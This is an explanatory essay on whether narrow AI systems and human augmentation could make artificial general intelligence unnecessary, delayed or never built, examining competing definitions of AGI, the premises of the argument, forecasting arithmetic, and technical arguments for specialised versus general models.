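# Could narrow AI make artificial general intelligence unnecessary or unlikely?

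## Narrow AI, general AI and human augmentation

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software designed for one task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting protein shapes or playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do, or quickly learn to do, nearly every intellectual task people can do, at their level or better. Several large technology companies say they are trying to build AGI, usually citing new medicines, faster science and higher productivity as the reasons. Some people doubt that the goal is worth pursuing, or that anyone will reach it soon. They argue that strong specialised systems, together with people made more capable by technology, could meet most of the needs that AGI's backers have in mind, so AGI might arrive late or never.

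The strength of this argument depends a lot on what its terms mean, and people have long used "AGI" in particular to mean different things.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Narrow AI is easier to define than general AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) describes a narrow system as one that needs retraining before it can take on a new task. Another useful test he gives is whether its scope is predictable. A top chess program may play a move that no grandmaster foresaw, but it will only play chess.

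A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many unrelated tasks, whether or not it counts as AGI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the standard example. Their basic training consists of a single task, predicting the next word of a text, but Aguirre thinks it misleading to call them narrow on that basis, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google similarly told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a model that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended set of requests. If they are right, a model's generality should be judged much more by how many tasks the finished system can handle than by how many it was trained on.

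Breadth is also separate from skill. Musser gives the example that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the earliest large language models were barely articulate but general. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore grades performance and generality separately, on a grid. Performance runs from "emerging" (about the level of an unskilled person) to better than every human, with levels between them at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. Generality has only two columns, narrow and general, which is probably too few. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between them, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five grades of generality, from mastery of a single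 game to the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

### Why definitions of AGI disagree

The term "artificial general intelligence" had begun to take on different meanings before it was widely known. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, coined it again as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition put more emphasis on self-understanding, autonomy and learning to solve problems that nobody had posed when the system was made. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history.

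*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence along two axes. The first is whether a system qualifies through what it can already do or through what it can learn to do. The second is the range of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do.

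Some well-known definitions sit far apart on this map. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is about what a system can do across the tasks people get paid for. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues want a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is also about what it can do but covers human thinking as a whole. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they mean every environment a computer could in principle simulate. François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues are closest to Chollet. They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to beat people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people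 cannot do. They would score it by how fast it learns.

The sorting is imperfect. Goldfeder and colleagues treat Morris and colleagues' grid as a definition based on performing tasks, although its "general" column explicitly includes learning new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues find fault with all the rival definitions of general intelligence. They argue that no system could handle an unlimited range of tasks, because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks would leave nothing for any one of them. A definition based on what a system can do is hard to test, because the list of tasks never ends. A definition based on the human range contradicts itself, they say, because people are not general. Evolution made us good at what we needed for survival and poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. Demis Hassabis,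 the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain ever has enough of these.

This dispute has less bearing than it might seem on whether anyone needs AGI or will build it, because it is mostly about whether the breadth of human abilities should be called "general". A system with that breadth would be just as useful and disruptive under any other label.

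The difference between doing and learning matters much more. A company that owned a separate specialised system for every job in today's economy might already have AGI under OpenAI's charter, which refers to "systems" in the plural and does not obviously exclude a collection of them. Under a definition based on learning, the company would not have AGI until its collection could learn a job that did not exist when the engineers finished building it.

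Definitions of AGI also differ in how demanding they are. Aguirre calls a system "full" AGI only if it performs at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, a standard he concedes no human meets. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. In September 2026, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made similar claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

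Better evidence about the models would not necessarily end such disputes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that when a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as AGI. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people forecasting different things.

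The argument that narrow AI makes AGI unlikely fails under the most lenient definitions of AGI, because by those definitions AGI arrived in 2023. The argument is only interesting under a stricter definition, which requires human-level performance across nearly the whole range of human abilities, including the ability to take on new tasks.

### Breadth and autonomy

AI systems differ in how many tasks they can do and in how much they do without a person. Tool AI informs or assists people, who still make the decisions and take the actions. An agent pursues a task over many steps and acts without a person approving each one. Either kind can be narrow or broad.

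Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems on autonomy and generality. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, goes from 0 (the system acts only as a person dictates) to 5 (it performs all tasks with no oversight). Their generality scale also ends at 5.

| System | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
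| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

The car has the highest autonomy of the four systems but a low score for breadth. The chatbot is broader than the car but has the least autonomy, because it answers questions and leaves any action to the user. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and newer models have long since replaced both language models in the table. But a system with more breadth clearly does not always have more autonomy, which is enough to treat the two as separate properties.

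In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) imagines a translation system that has knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives because that knowledge improves its translations. The system takes in text and outputs text. Drexler would call its knowledge of the world general and its performance superintelligent, but he would not call it an agent. He does consider an autonomous car an agent, because it plans and makes decisions as it goes.

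*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, attributes autonomy to how someone configures the system, regardless of which tools the system can reach. The same model can therefore be a tool in one configuration and an agent in another.

Some definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, require autonomy, and Aguirre reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence combined. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately. That seems the better choice here, because otherwise "we do not need AGI" could mean either that the world can do without broad systems or that very broad systems are acceptable as long as people stay in charge of them. Aguirre takes the second view. The "Tool AI" he recommends in place of AGI combines narrow systems with general-purpose AI of roughly human ability, under guaranteed control. He is arguing against autonomy in very broad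 and capable systems, which gives little support to the idea that narrow systems alone would be enough.

### Four cases

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is easy to classify as both narrow and a tool. It takes a protein's sequence and returns a predicted shape, and a scientist decides what to do with the prediction. Its extraordinary accuracy at this task does not make it any less narrow.

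A self-driving system is easy to classify by autonomy but a little harder to classify by breadth, because driving involves several tasks: planning, avoiding obstacles, obeying traffic rules and balancing safety against speed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 2 for generality, the grade for a closely related bundle of tasks. It still counts as narrow, because these abilities all serve driving and wouldn't help with unrelated work such as preparing a tax return. But the example shows that "one small family of tasks" has no precise boundary.

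A current frontier language model with tools is clearly a general-purpose model, and it is an agent whenever its operator lets it run through many steps unattended. Whether it is AGI is harder to say, partly because it is unclear what to assess. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, but they admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect can be large. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one test of unfamiliar games with standard software around it and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The other difficulty is that a model does not automatically update its underlying knowledge when it encounters something new. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive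 by 2028* (2026) reports that Hassabis lists continuous learning among the missing pieces for this reason. This limitation may not matter to someone who defines AGI by what a system can do now, but it does matter to someone who defines it by learning.

The hardest case is a program that routes each request to one of a thousand specialised systems. No single part of it is general, but Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it accomplishes, not how, and they point out that the human brain has modules too. A frontier model may be similar inside, since Goldfeder and colleagues note that some models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. The AGI Society cautions, however, that abilities several systems show between them are not automatically abilities of any one of those systems.

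The answer probably depends on how the program handles request number 1,001, which no specialist covers. If the router fails and engineers have to build another specialist, the engineers do the learning, and the program is a large collection of narrow AI. If the program can quickly produce the missing specialist itself, it meets the definition of AGI, even if it is built from many separate parts. Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a growing collection of services includes a service for developing new services, and he says that this comprehensiveness "does the work of the G in AGI". An argument that specialists make AGI unnecessary therefore can't rely on a router that extends itself, because it would show only that one way of building AGI makes another unnecessary.

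### Human augmentation

The argument also involves human augmentation, which means raising people's mental abilities. It comes in three kinds. Software augmentation gives people programs to think and work with, such as search engines and AI assistants that draft and check work. Brain–computer interfaces are devices that connect to the nervous system to read or send signals. Biological augmentation changes the body, for example through drugs or genetics.

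Software augmentation and tool AI are largely the same thing, with one term focusing on the user and the other on the software. For example, an analyst who works all day with a chatbot is augmented by a general-purpose model.

### Unnecessary, delayed, never

People who make the argument easily shift between three conclusions. One is that AGI is unnecessary, meaning that other means could do what people want AGI for. The other two, that AGI will be delayed and that it will never arrive, are predictions.

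Whether AGI is "delayed" also depends on when it was expected. In December 2025 Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and he has since moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029. An AGI that arrived in 2031 would be late by his latest estimate but within the range he gave in December 2025. A more useful baseline is the date at which AGI would have arrived without strong narrow systems, though nobody can observe that date.

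AGI could turn out to be unnecessary, be delayed, or never arrive, and any one of these can be true without the other two. AGI would be unnecessary but not delayed if specialised systems and well-equipped people were already curing diseases and designing materials, and a laboratory built AGI on schedule anyway because it feared that a rival would. Aguirre sees the present in a similar way. He thinks that AI tools could deliver the benefits, but that companies and governments are racing towards AGI all the same. AGI would be delayed but still needed if a long shortage of computer chips held it back from 2030 to 2045 while problems that no specialist could handle piled up. It would be needed but never arrive if governments agreed on a permanent ban and enforced it, leaving those problems unsolved. Strictly speaking, this would not be a delay, because a delay ends.

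## The argument and the premises it needs

People who think narrow AI could take AGI's place differ on whether AGI would then be unnecessary, late or never built.

### Who has made the argument

The essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry in the philanthropic Future Fund's A.I. Worldview Prize contest, presents two bets. The first bet is that a thousand different narrow networks will outperform a single AGI at any real business or military goal, if both sides get the same data, memory and computing power. The author expects an AGI to take longer to train, to need more checking because people can ask it for so many things, and to answer more slowly. The second bet is that people will find narrow systems doing almost everything they are comfortable letting AI do, will see AGI as all risk and no extra performance, and so will never bother with it "after proving that we can do it".

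The author does not think AGI is far off, and sees only two large obstacles left: networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, and they struggle to work out causes and formulas from what they observe. The author thinks both will more likely than not be overcome within five to ten years, but predicts in the comments under the essay that AGI research "will grind to a halt as soon as it succeeds". On this view, AGI arrives more or less on schedule and then goes unused.

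A commenter objected that general AI may be cheaper and more robust, because a company could take one existing general model, connect it to cheap robot hardware and give it a list of rules. The author answered that AutoML, software that designs and trains other models automatically, gives narrow AI the same reach and could produce a new specialist within minutes. The author concedes a lot here, because such a system would count as AGI, as would a router that builds its own missing specialists.

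The essay's safety argument is much less convincing now than when it was written. The argument is that a network with frozen weights (the numbers it learned in training) cannot carry out a plan with several stages, because it does not know which steps it has finished. The same commenter pointed out that many ordinary tasks require some memory of what just happened, and that this memory makes complex plans possible. Current agents work in much this way. Their weights stay fixed, but the model can read a running record of what it has done so far.

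Karl von Wendt, who writes about AI risk, makes a more modest claim. In *A song for a better future with AI*, he recalls a 2023 post in which he argued for a middle way between stopping AI development and racing towards AGI. Developers would concentrate on specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which he thought were unlikely to become uncontrollable and could still achieve almost everything that AGI could. He granted in the post that a self-improving AGI could probably do things that no network of specialised tools could, and that building all those tools might cost more. He accepted these drawbacks for as long as nobody knows how to make an AGI pursue goals that are good for people. He also supported a moratorium on AGI, but admitted to sceptical commenters that his proposal would be very difficult to put into practice. He concludes that AGI is unnecessary and wants regulation to stop it,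 but he does not predict that regulation will do so.

Other versions of the argument involve human augmentation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that perhaps nobody will ever build AGI and AI will just make people far more capable, which he would still call "a huge win". Aguirre argues for both tool AI and new governance.

Some arguments for a late AGI do not involve narrow AI. *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon* tries to make the best case for that side, although its author considers AGI almost inevitable. It argues that progress happens only where enough capable people have time to work on a problem, and that there is probably no easy path to AGI, because thousands of people have worked on AI for decades without producing it. The essay suggests that halving the funding for AI could move AGI from 2030 to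 2060, but gives no calculation for those dates. If AGI is hard, it needs sustained funding, so a fall in demand could delay it substantially.

Forecasters seem to have rarely argued that narrow AI is enough. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) summarises the arguments that teams made in a 2022 tournament with 169 forecasters. Their reasons for expecting advanced AI late included the difficulty of generalising from one task to many, deliberate slowdowns and possible legislation. The summary lists no argument that specialised systems would make AGI pointless. The closest is one team's remark that funding or academic trends might draw researchers away from the problems the tournament used as a test.

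### Six premises

Taken together, these versions rest on six claims:

1. Specialised systems do the work as well as a general system would, and as cheaply.
2. They leave little valuable work over.
3. Progress in narrow AI does not itself lead to AGI.
4. AGI stays hard to build.
5. Regulation stops the people who still want to build it.
6. Augmented people do the work that specialised systems cannot.

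None of these writers asserts all six premises. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* rejects the premise that AGI stays hard, and it does not rely on regulation either. Its author relies instead on a claim about motives. For example, the author expects China's leaders to want to stop AGI because they spent decades gaining power and would not hand it to an untested machine.

How many of the premises someone needs depends on the conclusion they want to reach.

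| Conclusion | Premises it needs | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is unnecessary | 1 and 2 | 6 for 2 |
| Narrow AI delays AGI | 1, 2 and 3 | 6 for 2 |
| AGI never arrives, and narrow AI is part of the reason | 1, 2 and 3, with either 4 or 5 holding permanently | 6 for 2 |

The claim that AGI is unnecessary does not depend on how hard AGI is to build or what the law allows, because it does not predict what anyone will do. It can also hold with a weaker version of premise 1, since someone who agrees with von Wendt about the dangers can accept specialists that cost somewhat more than AGI would. Nor does it need premise 2 if augmented people can do the work that specialists leave undone, because the conclusion is the same either way.

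A delay also requires that narrow progress does not bring AGI closer. Otherwise, money that leaves AGI research might still speed up AGI indirectly. How long the delay lasts depends on how hard AGI is to build and how strong regulation is. If AGI were only a year's work away, losing half the funding might delay it by about a year. If it needed thirty years of expensive research, the same loss could delay it by decades.

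For AGI never to arrive, something has to stop everyone who still wants to build it. Lasting difficulty or lasting regulation could do this. In an extreme form, either could be enough alone, regardless of narrow AI. If AGI were physically impossible, for example, it would never arrive however good or bad narrow AI was. But narrow AI could also reduce demand for AGI, so that weaker obstacles would be enough. A ban that would collapse if every large company wanted AGI might hold if only a few enthusiasts did, and a project costing a trillion dollars might go unfunded if cheaper tools could already do most of what AGI was wanted for.

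### What the premises are worth together

If the argument needs all six premises, it can be unlikely to succeed even when each premise is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the premises are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true. The chance that all six are true is then 0.7^6, or about 12%.

But the argument needs only one of lasting difficulty and effective regulation. The chance that at least one holds is 1 − (0.3 × 0.3), or 91%. With the other four premises still at 70% each, the total rises to about 22%. If augmented people can also stand in for premise 2, the chance that at least one of that pair holds is also 91%, and the total is about 41%. The claim that AGI is unnecessary needs only premise 1 and one of that pair, which gives about 64%. The same six judgements therefore give totals from 12% to 64%, depending on the conclusion and on which premises can replace each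 other.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If six premises each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 0 to 70%, depending on how the premises are related. Suppose there is an even chance that broad ability is inherently expensive, and that each premise independently has a 90% chance of being true if it is and a 50% chance if it isn't. Each premise still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all six are true is about 27%, more than double the earlier figure.

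Correlation has the opposite effect on substitutes. If lasting difficulty and effective regulation always succeeded or failed together, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall from 91% to 70%, the same as for either alone. If each tended to succeed where the other failed, that chance would be higher than 91%.

Some of the premises probably make each other more likely, and others less. If generality is expensive, specialists keep their cost advantage and AGI also stays hard, so those two premises support each other. But the difficulty of AGI may well make regulation less likely. One of the teams in Hadshar's summary expected legislation if people came to fear AI as a threat to humanity, and they are more likely to fear AGI when it looks close than when it looks hopelessly difficult. If so, regulation is more likely in the cases where difficulty doesn't stop AGI, and the two premises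 together support the argument better than either would alone.

Other combinations weaken the argument. Narrow systems good enough to leave little work for AGI would presumably include excellent systems for writing software and designing chips, which AGI researchers could also use. Augmentation has a similar problem, because much of today's software augmentation means giving people general-purpose models. The better these substitutes for AGI become, the harder it may be to argue that narrow progress does not lead to AGI.

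### A forecast made by multiplication

The best-known use of this kind of arithmetic in the debate about AGI is Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). They estimate the chance of "transformative AGI", roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks, including physical work, at human cost or less. They break the event into ten steps and give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

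| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
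| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is about 38%, for a combined probability of 0.4%.

This figure is low largely because of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of AGI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls the definition "relatively extreme" and prefers to think about when AI will have a very large economic effect. A system that could do nearly every intellectual task but cost $100 an hour and had no body would be AGI in the usual sense, but it would fail their test. Without the steps about running costs, robots and mass production of chips, their remaining estimates multiply to about 9%. This calculation is rough because each estimate assumes success at the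 earlier steps, but it shows that 0.4% is not their estimate for AGI in the usual sense.

The main objection to the method came from a commenter who called the forecast "very unnecessarily conjunctive". Success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, AGI would need fewer chips if algorithms were much better. The commenter compared the forecast to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its average. That chance is 50%, but someone who required each of the five to be above its own average would get one half multiplied by itself five times, or about 3%.

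Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that each probability they multiplied was conditional on success at the earlier steps, and that some would be far lower otherwise. That is a good answer to the charge that they ignored correlation, but it only partly answers the point about compensation. Conditioning on success at every earlier step still leaves out cases where one step fails and AGI arrives by a different route. The commenter later conceded that the paper considers algorithms much more efficient than the brain, and that this possibility is central to its cost estimate.

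Another objection is that a 62% chance of derailment looks far too high. The paper gives the five technical steps together only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, so if they do happen, they will probably happen shortly before 2043, leaving little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. Sanders replied that the derailments come before transformative AGI, not after it. The calculation starts with the chance that transformative AGI would arrive if nothing went wrong, then accounts for the chance that something goes wrong along the way. The objector had doubted that the paper followed this method consistently, since it sometimes discusses derailments as if AGI already existed. Sanders answered that he expects AGI to come quite some time before transformative AGI, so a derailment could happen between the two. He also conceded to a critic that the paper's odds of derailment over Taiwan might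 be too high, because they were based too heavily on where companies make chips today.

Christiano disagrees because he thinks AI that automates research and development would make AGI arrive much sooner, and he considers this among the most important considerations in forecasting AGI. In a discussion of the forecast, one side argued that an AGI cannot help build the chips needed for its own training, so the forecast can count only the effects of its predecessors, such as better narrow AI or an expensive early AGI. Based on experience with these predecessors, the writer expected no explosion in the construction of chip factories and power plants. This is again the third premise, that narrow progress does not itself lead to AGI. A forecaster who changed their mind about it would have to change most of the numbers in the table.

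Parts of the forecast have become outdated since 2023. The 40% for fast learning was based largely on the assumption that an AGI would have to learn by trial and error in the real world, one attempt at a time. The commenter objected that tens of thousands of copies could practise in parallel. The authors replied that this works for the board game Go, where a computer can simulate and score the games, but much less well for driving, where companies need fleets of cars and human supervisors. Developers now train models on many parallel attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The authors' point still applies to physical work.

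The 16% for running costs has held up poorly too. The commenter calculated that, by the paper's estimate of the computation in a brain, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, should behave like a brain with about a thousand neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders denied believing this. But language models now do many writing and programming tasks for a small fraction of what an hour of skilled work costs. Computation therefore looks like a much smaller barrier than 16% suggests, at least for work at a computer.

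Sanders also took companies' low investment as a sign that the people with the most information thought AGI was remote. He estimated that even a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value of AGI for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion, and nobody was investing anything close to that. Large technology companies have since raised their spending on data centres to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. That is still well short of trillions, but it no longer suggests that they think AGI is remote. The increased spending also makes the 46% estimate for chips and power look low.

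Other steps are still unresolved. Cheap, capable robots are not yet available for most physical work, and researchers disagree about whether current algorithms are enough. War, pandemics and depression have not derailed AI development so far, but they still could in the seventeen years before 2043.

### When both sides multiply

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made AGI look unlikely by listing everything that has to go right for it, and the invented example above makes a world without AGI look unlikely in the same way. Anyone can do this to a view they reject, because nearly every prediction becomes a long list of conditions when spelled out in enough detail.

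Forecasters call one form of this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny one. The result is too low if they forget that success at the early stages makes the later ones more likely, are reluctant to put any stage close to 100%, or leave out routes that skip a stage.

AGI either arrives by 2043 or it doesn't, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%. If a believer's six conditions for its arrival and a sceptic's six conditions for its non-arrival each have a 12% chance of all being met, the total is 24%, and the remaining 76% must belong to routes that neither of them listed. Each 12% is therefore the probability of one particular route, not a forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2043.

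Forecasters' answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast among "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-range questions, was a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance by 2100. In a later survey, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The definitions differ, so the answers need not match, but Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent even where the questions were more alike.

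In a debate about whether AI could cause human extinction, Sanders argued that people who expect a break with precedent carry more of the burden. Sceptics can point out that nobody has ever built AGI or a technology that killed everyone, so the other side has to supply a model of how that will change, and such models naturally have many steps. This seems reasonable as a starting point, but it depends on which precedent is chosen. If the precedent is instead that AI systems have been getting broader for years, the sceptic has to explain why that will stop.

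The number of premises is therefore a poor guide to whether the argument is good. A better test is to identify the premises that have no substitute and assess the evidence for them. For a prediction that narrow AI will delay or prevent AGI, those premises are that specialized systems can match a general one and that progress in narrow AI does not lead to AGI.

### From unneeded to unbuilt

Even if both claims were true, the argument would need another inference, because people may build a technology they do not need out of rivalry, curiosity, a desire for prestige or a mistaken belief that they need it. Von Wendt's commenters raised a version of this objection when they asked how anyone could stop every person and country from building AGI, in this century and later ones.

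The claim that nobody will build AGI also requires everyone able to build it to decide against it. Suppose that twenty companies and governments are able to, and that each independently has a 90% chance of deciding against it. The chance that all twenty do so is only about 12%. Their decisions would not be independent, since a project that looks pointless to one company may look pointless to the others, and this raises the figure. But rivalry lowers it, because one laboratory that starts gives the rest a reason to follow.

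People who doubt that AGI is coming often compare it with technologies that were once widely expected, such as flying cars, fusion power, video phones and self-driving cars. Some of these arrived late, and others may never arrive because technology developed in a different direction. The comparison is a good reason not to treat any forecast as certain, but the examples differ in ways that matter to the argument.

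Fusion power is late because it is difficult, and plenty of people still want it. It supports the premise that AGI may stay hard, but it isn't evidence about whether a lack of demand would stop AGI. Self-driving cars were late for the same reason, and they now carry passengers in some cities. Video phones are an awkward example for supporters of narrow AI, because the dedicated device never caught on but people got video calls anyway on general-purpose computers and smartphones.

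Flying cars fit the argument best. Ordinary cars and aircraft meet most of the need, and a vehicle that does both jobs tends to do each of them worse. Engineers have built flying cars, but few people have bought them. The example therefore supports a prediction that AGI would find few users, much like the bet that people will prove AGI possible and then leave it alone, but not a prediction that nobody will build it.

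The technologies on the list were also chosen because they disappointed. A fair test would start from every technology experts once expected, including those critics called unnecessary but that spread anyway, and count how many of them were bypassed. Without that count, the comparison cannot be used to estimate a probability.

Another difference is that a flying car has little effect on the world until many people own one, while an AGI could have a large effect even if only one laboratory ran it. The laboratory could make copies and set them to work on research, including research on better AI. If Christiano is right about how much that would speed things up, weak demand from everyone else would matter little.

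## Do specialised systems perform better than general ones?

The premise that specialised systems do the work as well and as cheaply as a general system combines a claim about quality with one about cost. There are theoretical arguments for and against the claim about quality. Researchers have also begun to compare the two kinds of system directly, though rarely under equal conditions.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

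Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialised systems partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all procedures that search for the best solution to a problem perform equally well on average if every logically possible problem counts equally. Wolpert proved similar results for procedures that learn from examples.

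Suppose, for example, that a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible strings, and each three-digit beginning belongs to two of them, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Any rule for guessing will therefore be right for exactly 8 of the 16. Even after 000, guessing that the pattern will continue is no better than guessing that it will break.

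But this depends on counting all 16 strings equally, and real tasks are not drawn at random from all possible tasks. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours, and the same laws of physics hold in every laboratory. The theorem shows that a program needs some assumptions about its problems to do better than chance, but not that those assumptions have to be narrow. A general system whose assumptions fit the real world well could in principle outperform specialised systems at every task people care about.

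Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem as their point that finite resources cannot cover an unlimited range of tasks. This is a separate argument, and it is more persuasive when they apply it to ordinary tasks. If a task leaves room for improvement, they say, a system that concentrates on it can typically gain more than one that must also cover unrelated tasks. They add that many planning problems are intractable in the worst case, and that an agent limited to certain environments and goals can avoid those cases. A general planner could use the same shortcuts, but only if it recognised which kind of problem it faced.

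Another argument for specialisation comes from biology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. The comparison is imperfect, because an organism cannot change bodies between environments, while a program can use different parts of itself for different inputs.

### When tasks get in each other's way

Negative transfer happens when training a model on one task makes it worse at another. During training, each example shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on it. If two tasks shift the same parameter in opposite directions, the parameter can settle at a value that suits neither task.

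Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Two specialised models would reach zero error, one with w = 1 for task A and the other with w = −1 for task B. A single model trained equally on both tasks would settle at w = 0, with an error of 1 on each. Suppose the single model also receives a signal, t, which is 1 for task A and −1 for task B, and has a second parameter, v, that multiplies the signal. If it uses w + vt in place of w, then w = 0 and v = 1 give zero error on both tasks. In this example, the single model performs as well as the two specialised ones once it has a second parameter and a way to tell the tasks apart.

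Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar remedy at a much larger scale in *Intern-S1-Pro*. They trained a language model on scientific data and ordinary text, and they warn that mixing the two directly can cause negative transfer and confused reasoning. To avoid this, they rewrote database entries as prose, varied the wording of the instructions, and put a different standing instruction before each kind of data to help the model distinguish them.

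Many large models also reduce interference through their design. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each piece of text. Intern-S1-Pro has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 22 billion at a time, with eight experts active in each of these layers.

Goldfeder and colleagues see such designs as an acknowledgment that uniform generality has limits, because the models get their breadth from specialised parts. The word "expert" is a little misleading, though, because developers do not usually assign one expert to chemistry and another to law. The router and the experts learn together, and the resulting division of labour often doesn't match any recognisable subject or profession. The experts also share the rest of the network and what it has learned.

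Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats a mixture-of-experts model as a single fixed system because the routing depends only on the input. This seems right when asking whether anyone needs AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry might match a protein specialist if it recovered specialisation internally, but the user would then still get both services from one general system.

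### What a general system gains from breadth

Learning one task can also make a model better at another. A model that learns to translate French into English learns things about French that help it translate French into German. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of recommendation systems, which choose better content for one user by learning from the preferences of similar users.

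El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialists, but they also present a statistical argument for generalists called Stein's paradox. It is surprising because it doesn't require the tasks to have anything to do with each other. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of ten quantities. The obvious approach is to use each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that, with three or more quantities, a method that uses all the measurements together can always achieve a lower expected total squared error. The best-known such method, which Stein published with Willard James, shrinks every measurement x towards zero by the same proportion:

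estimate = (1 − (d − 2)σ²/S) × x

Here d is the number of quantities, σ² is the variance of the noise, and S is the sum of the squares of all the measurements. If the variance is 1 and all ten true values are zero, the expected total error falls from 10 to 2. If the true values are far from zero, S is large and the improvement almost vanishes, but the expected total error is never higher than with separate estimates.

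This guarantee covers only the total error. The estimate for a quantity far from the others can be worse than its own measurement. Stein's paradox therefore doesn't guarantee that a general model will do better at a single task, such as predicting protein shapes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also point out that the argument ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from.

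The best-known argument for general methods is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton found that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of the field into their programs, made quick progress, and then lost to simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power.

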